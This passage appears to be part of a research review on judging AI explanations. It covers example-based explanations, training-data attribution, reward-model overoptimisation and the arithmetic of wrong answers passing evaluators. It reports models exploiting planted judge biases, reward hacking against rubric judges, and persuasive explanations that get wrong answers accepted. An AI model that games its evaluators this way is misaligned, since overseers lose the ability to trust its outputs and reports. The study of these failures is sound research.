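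Similarity to the human-written rationale did no better (0.041). It compares whole texts, but a reader may need only one fact from a text, or may reach the right answer from a bad one. For example, one rationale that counted as useful dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but people who read it still correctly answered that Al Capone could have read the movement's works. Joshi and colleagues' own measure is also flawed in this respect, because it counts a false rationale as useful when it happens to lead people to the correct answer.

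A better predictor of a rationale's usefulness was whether it helped people answer related questions. People who read that the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85 can work out whether the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland and whether it is bigger. Rationales that were useful for the original question tended to help with related ones, and human-written rationales helped most.

Joshi and colleagues turned this into an automatic score, GEN-U, by having small language models answer the related questions in place of people. For each question, a rationale gets −1 if the model answers wrongly with it, 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if the model answers correctly both with and without it. The rationale's score is the most common of these values. GEN-U's association with human usefulness was 0.227, which is still low but much higher than for the other two measures.

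They then trained T5-Large further, using GEN-U as a reward. This goes beyond imitation because it rewards a rationale for its effect on a reader. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share of "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test had 458 questions, so these changes amount to about 9, 18 and 9 questions.

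### Later findings

Those models are very weak by today's standards, but more capable models still don't reliably write useful explanations. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), though Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, wrote the most helpful reasoning.

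A weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a person in this test, as it is in GEN-U. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales for or against an answer changed how plausible both people and models found it, and that the models were more easily swayed.

Explanations can also be unsuited to their audience. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), readers judged that GPT-4's explanations suited the intended level of education 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from the web.

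Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to exam problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct accepted 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 54% without the explanation and 58% with it, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

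## Pointing to similar training examples

A model can support an output with cases from its training data that have known right answers, rather than with an argument. The evaluator then only has to judge how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested this with photographs of butterflies and moths. If a model classifies a photograph as a moth, it can justify the answer by showing the most similar moth in its training data, and someone who knows little about insects can compare the two pictures. Alternatively, the model can withhold its answer and show both the most similar moth and the most similar butterfly, so that the evaluator chooses between them. Liu and colleagues call this neutral decision support.

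### Nearest neighbours

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the answer from that list. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, treated two inputs as similar if their representations were close together. Their method works like this:

1. Run every training example through the trained network and store its representation and label.
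2. Run the new input through the network and compute the squared distance $d_i$ from its representation to that of each stored example $i$.
3. Keep the set $K$ of the $k$ nearest examples, and give each a weight $w_i$ that shrinks with distance.
4. Add up the weights for each label. The label with the largest total wins.

The weights are

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-d_i/T)}{\sum_{j\in K}\exp(-d_j/T)},$$

where $T$ sets how quickly they fall off with distance. Suppose that $k=3$, $T=1$, and these are the four training photographs nearest to a new one:

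| Training photograph | Label | Squared distance | Share of the vote | Share if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | moth | 0.25 | 44% | – |
| B | moth | 0.50 | 35% | 46% |
| C | butterfly | 1.00 | 21% | 28% |
| D | butterfly | 1.05 | 0% | 26% |

The vote is 79% for moth. Without A, photograph D would become the third neighbour and butterfly would win with 54%, so this prediction depends on a single photograph.

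An evaluator who sees A and B can judge whether they resemble the new photograph. They can also check in a field guide that A really is a moth, which is useful because Rajani and colleagues often found mislabelled training examples among the neighbours of inputs that their model got wrong. But the evaluator can't tell that the model left out C, the neighbour with a different label. A model that picks its own examples can choose from many sets, and most evaluators will never see the rest of the training data. A fixed rule, such as always showing the nearest example of each class, would take that choice away from the model.

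Nearest training examples that don't resemble the input can also expose a mistake. One of Rajani and colleagues' models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. It wrongly decided that a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air contradicted one saying his feet weren't touching the ground. The nearest training examples were about boxers, a woman with a glass bottle, a woman with dogs, and a running woman. All were contradictions, and all mentioned purple clothes and other colours. The model had apparently learned to associate colours with contradiction, and a separate test of which words influenced its answer supported this. An evaluator can see that these examples are irrelevant to whether the man's feet were touching the ground without knowing anything about the model.

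### Did the example cause the output?

Even when A looks just like the new photograph, it may have had little effect on the model's answer. The network normally computes its answer in its final layer, without using any stored examples. Rajani and colleagues tested whether neighbours matter to training by removing the 10% of training examples that their method retrieved most often and retraining the model from scratch. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. The retrieved examples therefore matter more on average than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show that a particular neighbour caused a particular output.

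The direct test would be to remove one example, retrain, and see how the output changes, but this would take a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on example $z$, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ records how that loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. For a training example $z$ and a new case $z'$, the influence score is

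$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also tends to improve the model's prediction of $z'$, and the score is usually positive. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how far the parameters would move before rising loss on the other training examples outweighed the improvement on $z$. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if developers retrained the model without $z$.

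*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to doubt such estimates. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but neural network training rarely does. Random differences between training runs also affect which examples seem to matter. And removing examples one at a time can miss the effect of a group. If a novel appears a hundred times in the training data, removing one copy may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the text from those copies. Evaluators have no practical way to check the scores, and the highest-scoring examples may not look relevant to them.

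Wrapper boxes avoid the estimate by making the examples the basis of the prediction. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a network as usual, then replace its final layer with a simple method such as the nearest-neighbour vote. In the worked example, A, B and C would fully determine the answer once the network had produced the representations.

Using the nearest-neighbour vote has little effect on accuracy. With one network, the vote was about one percentage point more accurate than the original at detecting toxic statements, and about 0.8 points less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the differences across networks, tasks and methods were not statistically significant.

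But a few neighbours may still explain the model's decision poorly. With the nearest-neighbour vote, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 of about 6,900 training examples to change a decision about a toxic statement. Unlike in the worked example, there were usually many similar examples left to replace any they removed. Other wrapper boxes can base one decision on thousands of examples. Showing them all would overwhelm the evaluator, while showing a few would again leave out part of the basis for the decision. Letting only a few examples vote would make the explanation short and complete but could reduce accuracy.

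Su and colleagues also kept the representations fixed when they removed examples, although the network had learned those representations from all the training data. Their method therefore explains the vote but not why the network places A so close to the new photograph. They haven't yet tested whether the examples help people.

### Making the resemblance visible to people

Two photographs with similar representations can look quite different to a person. The 2019 paper *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* describes a "meaning gap" in which systems have become good at finding neighbours with the right label, but people may not consider those neighbours similar. The paper tries to close this gap by training the network on pairs of examples, so that examples people group together get similar representations.

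One of its tests used images of skin lesions, which a person without medical expertise had sorted into 47 groups by appearance. When the pairs reflected only the diagnosis, the nearest training image came from the correct group for 16% of test images. When the pairs reflected the groups, this rose to 34%, which still left most matches in the wrong group, and diagnostic accuracy rose slightly, from 71.6% to 72.5%. The paper didn't test whether the improved matches helped anyone spot a wrong diagnosis.

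Liu and colleagues did test their method on people. They first showed crowdworkers a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 such judgements for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. They then trained a network both to classify pictures and to match these judgements. Let $d(a,b)$ be the distance between the representations of two pictures. For a reference picture $x$, the picture $x^+$ that the worker chose and the other picture $x^-$, the second part of the training minimises

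$$\max\big(d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+1,\;0\big).$$

This is zero once the chosen picture is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 1.

Liu and colleagues argue against a simpler approach, which is to keep the original classifier and use a separate network to find pictures that look alike. They say the examples would then be "persuasion rather than justification", because the measure of similarity used to choose them would have played no part in the model's answer.

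In the main experiment, new crowdworkers classified pictures using one example from each class, without seeing the model's answer. The table gives their accuracy.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, according to an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, after training on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier was right more than 97% of the time on both tasks, but its examples were worse than random ones for butterflies and moths, and no better than random ones for X-rays. So a model can be very accurate and still choose examples that mislead people. Training on human judgements of similarity fixed much of this problem, at least for pictures, which people can compare at a glance.

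The experiment measured how well people classify with the help of examples, which is slightly different from how well they judge a model's answers. Even with the best examples, they were less accurate than the classifiers alone. An evaluator needs help with the few cases that the model gets wrong, and the overall figures provide little information about those cases.

In another condition of the same experiment, Liu and colleagues paired the nearest example of the class the model predicted with the *furthest* example of the other class, which makes the model's answer look better than it should. Participants' accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays. The model was nearly always right, so pushing people towards its answer nearly always helped them. The same display would also push them towards the model's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues don't recommend it for actual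 use.

### Do examples help people catch errors?

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested more directly how well people catch a model's errors. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script new to them, along with three training examples of the digit the model had predicted. The model was wrong in half of the 36 cases.

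One group saw the nearest examples, and the other saw examples typical of the predicted digit. To find typical examples, Ford and Keane made an average picture of each digit from the median value of every pixel. They then chose the training images closest to this picture in the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the nearest examples. They also took about 13 seconds per case instead of 16. Both groups rated each prediction's correctness on a five-point scale. Wrong predictions received an average of 2.49 from people who saw typical examples and 2.83 from the other group, while right predictions received about 4.3 from both. Typical examples therefore improved soundness without reducing completeness.

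A likely reason is that when the model misreads a badly written 4 as a 7, the nearest 7s in the training data may be badly written too and look just like it, whereas ordinary 7s make the mismatch obvious. So the examples most useful to the evaluator may not be the ones closest to the input in the model's representation.

People didn't rate the typical examples as more helpful, and seeing them didn't change how much people trusted the system. A developer who chose between the two methods by asking people which they liked would have missed the improvement. The study had no group that saw the predictions without examples, so it can't show how much examples help overall.

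*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes contrasting results from research on different kinds of explanation. It cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and others in which people predicted incomes more accurately with example-based explanations than with no AI assistance when the AI was correct. This isn't strong evidence that the examples helped, because seeing the AI's correct prediction could have improved accuracy on its own.

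### Teaching people when to trust a model

Examples can also show people where a model does well and badly before they start using it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag assume that people decide whether to rely on a model by recalling similar cases, and fall back on their prior habits when they can't recall any. Their algorithm adds teaching examples one at a time, each time picking the example, and the region of similar cases around it, that would most reduce errors in the final decisions. If people learn as assumed and don't generalise too broadly, this achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

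For each example, the person first answers a question or lets the model answer it. They then see the correct answer, the model's answer and advice on whether to rely on the model. Next they see two contrasting cases that help show where the advice stops applying. Finally, they write down a lesson, for example that the model is bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geography.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 50 crowdworkers in each condition. They simulated a model that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, because the mistakes of a real model they examined formed only a few small regions. After nine teaching examples, people answered 15 questions without seeing the model's answers.

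The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how many words their answers shared with the correct ones. An untaught group scored 57.6, but had the advantage of seeing the model's answers. Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves. The taught group scored higher than the untaught group on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6), but lower on questions where they relied on the model (50.7 compared with 57.8).

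The half of the taught group who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the other half scored 53.5. When another method chose the examples and people didn't see the contrasting cases, only 14 of 50 wrote accurate lessons. Better teaching might therefore help more people, though those who wrote accurate lessons may have been better at the task to begin with, and even they often didn't follow their lessons.

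The method depends on honest examples. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone who faked the model's answers during teaching could train people to rely on the model whenever that person wanted them to.

### Tracing a language model's sources

The models discussed so far learned from labelled examples, but a language model learns from trillions of words, most of them unlabelled. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models for passages that match an output word for word. The data for the largest of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

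OLMoTrace finds the longest matching passages and keeps those that are long and contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the user's request and the model's response. Scanning the whole collection for each passage would take far too long, so the tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

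An editor could use such a tool to check a story for plagiarism. A close match to an existing novel would count against the story, whereas a close match to a moth photograph supports the classifier's answer. In one demonstration, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The editor can open the fan fiction and confirm that it contains the phrase, but can't tell whether the model learned the phrase there. The fan fiction may also have borrowed it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matched documents as causes of the output or as evidence for what it says.

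Rewording can hide a source from this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which names, such as those of variables, had changed. For passages of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Each changed name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that also occur in many other documents. The rewritten novel that Taylor and colleagues imagined would cause the same problem, so if the search finds nothing, the editor still doesn't know whether the story is original.

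Influence functions don't need matching words, but they often miss the relevant text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They retrained each model without the sentences relevant to certain facts and focused on facts that it then failed to learn. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both Paris and France. The best method averaged 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences mentioned only one of the two. Those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but they give an evaluator no reason to believe it.

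Larger models have the same problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. In that work, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which adjusts the model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated and measures which training examples the model then predicts better or worse. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on measures of influence. The method can trace style as well as facts, so it might lead an editor to a novel that shares no sentences with the story. But a novel can influence a story's style without the story being plagiarised, so the editor would still have to read both.

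These tools search the training data directly, so the model can't leave a source off the list, as it could if it wrote the list. They require access to the training data, which many developers keep private. They would also miss a novel the model never trained on, such as one a user pasted into the request.

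## How explanations enlarge the space of outputs

A model that gives an answer $y$ with an explanation $e$ has to choose a pair. If $Y$ is the set of possible answers and $E$ the set of possible explanations, the model chooses from the product set $Y\times E$, which contains every answer combined with every explanation. The sizes of the two sets multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$|Y\times E|=|Y|\,|E|,\qquad \log_2|Y\times E|=\log_2|Y|+\log_2|E|.$$

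The size of an output space in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, or the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to single one out. Choosing among four answers takes 2 bits. An explanation of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 adds $100\times\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 1,560 bits. Pointing to three of a million training examples adds about 57 bits.

| What the model adds to its answer | Possible explanations | Bits added |
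|---|---|---|
| The number of one passage out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Three of a million training examples | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 57 |
| 10 tokens of free text | 10⁴⁷ | 156 |
| 100 tokens of free text | 10⁴⁷⁰ | 1,560 |

Most of those 10⁴⁷⁰ strings are gibberish that no model would write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimated a model's effective number of choices for each token, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would make its text equally unpredictable. Alignment tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. But even 1.2 choices per token would leave about 83 million possible explanations of 100 tokens. These estimates also describe only the model as it is now, and further training on evaluators' scores can make a once improbable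 explanation common.

### Learning from few scores

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good explanation by chance before a reward can reinforce it. If it gives the right answer with probability $a$, and then a useful explanation with probability $u$, it needs $1/(au)$ tries on average to produce both. With $a=1/4$ and $u=1/1000$, that is 4,000 tries, compared with 4 for the answer alone. Imitation avoids this search. In the Go proposal on Arbital, for example, the model also has to produce both a move and a justification, but a person supplies a justification with every example move.

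People can score only a tiny part of the space. A million scores would cover about 1% of 83 million explanations for a single answer, and developers have to spread their scores over thousands of questions. A reward model has to score the remaining explanations, and its accuracy depends on how well it generalises from the ones people scored.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If evaluators make $M$ comparisons and training may move the model a KL distance of at most $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as

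$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

When the number of comparisons, $M$, limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory makes the pessimistic assumption that a comparison reveals nothing about outputs that weren't compared. But Aouad and colleagues found the same slow growth with real reward models, which do generalise to other outputs. They trained these models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences, and tested them on new prompts. The formula fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

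*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more alarming result about systems that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system does worse than one acting without any information, unless its designer supplies impractically much information about what they want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount restores good results. The proof relies on nearly all outcomes being worthless, which is more plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world than for a model explaining one answer.

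### Selecting an explanation that passes

Suppose the model's answer is wrong, and each explanation has a chance $p$ of getting the evaluator to accept it. One explanation fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent explanations all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, the probability that at least one explanation convinces the evaluator to accept a wrong answer is 63%. An evaluator who catches 99% of wrong answers when explanations are chosen at random would therefore miss most of them if the model could pick the most convincing of 100 explanations. If the evaluator's false positive rate is 10% with random explanations, letting the model choose from nine raises it to 61%.

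Developers sometimes give a model these tries explicitly. GopherCite wrote up to 64 answers with quotes and kept the one its reward model scored highest. With $p=1\%$, 64 tries would get a wrong answer accepted 47% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the tries are spread over the training run. Whenever a bad explanation passes, the reward makes similar explanations more likely, so $p$ rises.

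More capable models may also start with a higher $p$. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on a set of programming problems. 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. So an evaluator who has measured their false positive rate on one model can't assume it holds for a better one.

Explanations of the same wrong answer are not really independent. Every explanation may fail if the evaluator knows the right answer, or pass if they share the model's misconception. If $p$ is 2% for half of the questions and zero for the rest, it still averages 1%, but at least one of a hundred tries succeeds on only 43% of the questions instead of 63%.

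Iyengar found a gap of this kind in repeated attempts at maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If that rate held for every problem, ten tries would be expected to produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. Calculated from each problem's own solve rate, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Extra evaluators are also less useful when they make the same mistakes. When eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single verdict slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so extra verdicts help when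 the judges don't share the same mistake.

Training can also do better than independent tries, because a trick that works on one question may work on many others. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted biases in the judges that supplied the rewards. The models learned to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

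Soundness would make the size of the space harmless, because if no explanation can get a wrong answer accepted, then $p=0$ and the formula gives zero for every $n$. However many grids a model tries, it won't find a valid one that contains the wrong sudoku squares. It may still need a long search to find a good explanation for a right answer.

Most checks fall short of this. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs. Iyengar's formula gives the consequence for a model that makes many attempts at one question and submits a random one of those the checker accepts. Let $c$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $t$ the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and $f$ its false positive rate. However many attempts the model makes, the chance that it submits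 a correct one can't exceed

$$\frac{tc}{tc+f(1-c)}.$$

With $c=27\%$, $t=95\%$ and $f=10\%$, the ceiling is 78%. With $f=0$, it is 100%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that the false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the tasks that remained. If wrong acceptances are penalized, extra attempts soon do more harm than good.

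### What explanations make possible

The extra space also contains explanations that lead evaluators to accept right answers they would otherwise reject, such as the complete grid for a partial sudoku solution. If each honest explanation has a 20% chance of making a right answer clear to the evaluator, the same arithmetic gives an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent tries will do so.

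*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of explanations. Fourteen models that can read images judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and only the explanations changed. Adding a plausible explanation reduced the share of right answers that the judges rejected from 23% to about 12%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 42% to about 29%. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

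Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones. Generic text that gave no specific support for the answer made judges slightly less willing to accept it, so the shift seems to come from the explanations' content. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges' improvement on right answers nearly made up for their extra mistakes on wrong ones. A developer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the change. Cai and colleagues didn't train the explanations on the judges' verdicts, so their results leave out most of the effect of selection.

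### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what selection does to whole outputs. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

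Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance that the model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The first formula describes picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. Its gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline smaller. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but didn't overoptimise more.

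The gold model was right by definition in this experiment, so the decline came only from the proxy's failure to predict it. Real evaluators also make mistakes, such as accepting a wrong answer because of its explanation.

Overoptimisation still happens with newer methods. Developers now often use a language model to score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one scored the same responses to test questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

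As a remedy, they left a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that satisfying any particular one didn't guarantee a reward. In the later part of training, this raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. The decline became smaller but didn't stop.

Using a stronger judge in training reduces undeserved credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that the training judge newly credited a model with meeting, and measured the share of these credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The judges often gave credit when an answer met only part of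 a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely mentioned the right topic, and an explanation can gain approval in the same three ways.

Even the strong judge couldn't make up for a poor rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

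### Restricting the explanation

Giving the model fewer explanations to choose from reduces $n$, the number it actually tries, only if fewer are available than it would otherwise try. With $p=1\%$ and independent chances, a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing if the model can try five explanations. If it can try 1,000 passage numbers, one will almost certainly pass, even though the choice adds only 10 bits. Restrictions therefore help mainly when they lower $p$ by making bad explanations easier to reject.

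**Fixed templates.** With a template such as "passage __ rules out option __", the evaluator knows what to check and the model has no room for rhetoric. The training method HD-RL uses one for its explanations. But the blanks cover only what the designer thought of. If a template for judging stories has a blank for sources but none for hidden messages, the model has nowhere to disclose one.

Templates can also make the model's answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models and found that requiring structured output reduced the accuracy of most open-weight ones, while recent closed models lost little. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that a structured format barely changed Sonnet's accuracy on hard maths problems (88.7%, compared with 89.3%). It reduced the accuracy of Haiku, a smaller model, by 36 points under a standard length limit, mostly because the limit cut its answers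 short.

Both studies found that letting the model reason freely before it fills in the format recovers most of the loss. *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss to asking for the format, whereas *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it came mainly from software that prevents the model from writing anything outside that format. The software lowered one model's score by 25 points and another's by about 1, so developers would have to test their own model. The software guarantees only that the explanation has the right form, so a completed template can still be false.

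Instead of explaining its answer in prose, a model can point to a quote or a training example that it didn't write. The three-example pointers in the table still allow 1.7 × 10¹⁷ choices, so their advantage is that the evaluator can inspect the examples. However, a pointer leaves out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the answer, and some true claims have no short piece of evidence to point to.

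Pointers can also mislead. In a further test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that each answer named. Judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a written one, and 50.3% when they also saw the box. The box marked the object that the answer named, but that object was the wrong answer.

Limiting an explanation's length shrinks the theoretical space of outputs by about 15.6 bits for each token removed, but a ten-token explanation still has 156 bits. Short explanations take less time to check and have less room for padding, but a limit also rules out some of the best justifications, such as a complete sudoku grid or a long proof. A softer approach is to adjust the reward to correct for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that such a correction didn't relieve overoptimisation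 and may have made it worse. Even when a model can't gain by writing more, it can still exploit the evaluator's other errors.

The KL penalty applies to the answer and explanation together, but it may do little to discourage misleading explanations. Suppose that 1% of the explanations a model would write for a wrong answer get it accepted. If training makes the model write only those, in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/0.01)\approx4.6$. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.23. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, the gain in reward is much larger than the penalty.

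A $\beta$ of about 0.42 would keep the pass rate down to 10%. But if the model found a useful explanation for a right answer only 1% of the time, the same penalty would also limit the rate of useful explanations to 10%. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For GopherCite's 33,242 comparisons, that logarithm is at most 10.4, more than twice the distance in this example.

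**Fixing the answer first.** When the model chooses its answer and explanation together, it may choose a wrong answer because that answer has a convincing explanation. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and the model tries 100 explanations for each, each with a $p=1\%$ chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 300 passes is 95%. If the model has to commit to an answer first, it can't abandon a right answer for a wrong one that is easier to defend. But if it commits to a wrong answer, the chance that at least one of 100 explanations passes is still 63%.

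*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls this order "predict-then-explain". The model can reason privately before answering, but it can't correct a mistake it discovers while writing the explanation. The order is also not enough during training, because if the evaluator's acceptance rewards both the answer and the explanation, the model will learn to commit to answers it can defend. The answer needs a separate reward, such as one based on known correct answers. A separate translator model could write the explanation.

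An explanation can mislead even when the answer is fixed before the explanation is written. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, some explanations came from a model that was given a finished answer and had to justify it. These explanations reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, almost as much as reasoning that the model had produced together with the answer (13.8 points).

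## Rewarding explanations that evaluators approve of

The simplest way to train explanations is to show the evaluator the output and its explanation together and reward the model if they approve. GopherCite learned its quotes this way. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Evaluators approve outputs that look correct to them.
2. Outputs that look correct to them are correct.
3. A useful explanation makes a correct output look correct.
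4. Training makes the outputs and explanations that evaluators approve more common.

If all four premises hold, the model learns to give correct outputs and explain them usefully. Developers can support the first by paying evaluators for accuracy. The third is close to the definition of a useful explanation, and the fourth describes how reinforcement learning works. The second holds only as far as the evaluator can check the output. It holds for a sudoku solution shown with its complete grid, but not for a story whose list of sources is missing one.

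Suppose a share $c$ of the model's outputs are correct, and the evaluator accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. The model's average reward is then

$$ct+(1-c)f.$$

The model can raise its approval rate by being correct more often, by making correct outputs clearer, or by making wrong outputs more convincing. Suppose that $c=50\%$ of its outputs are correct, and that evaluators approve $t=80\%$ of the correct outputs and $f=40\%$ of the wrong ones. Raising $c$ by ten percentage points then raises approval by 4 points, while raising $f$ by ten points raises it by 5. As the model gets better at making wrong outputs convincing, being correct more often raises approval by less. If $f$ reaches 70%, the same ten-point increase in $c$ adds only 1 point.

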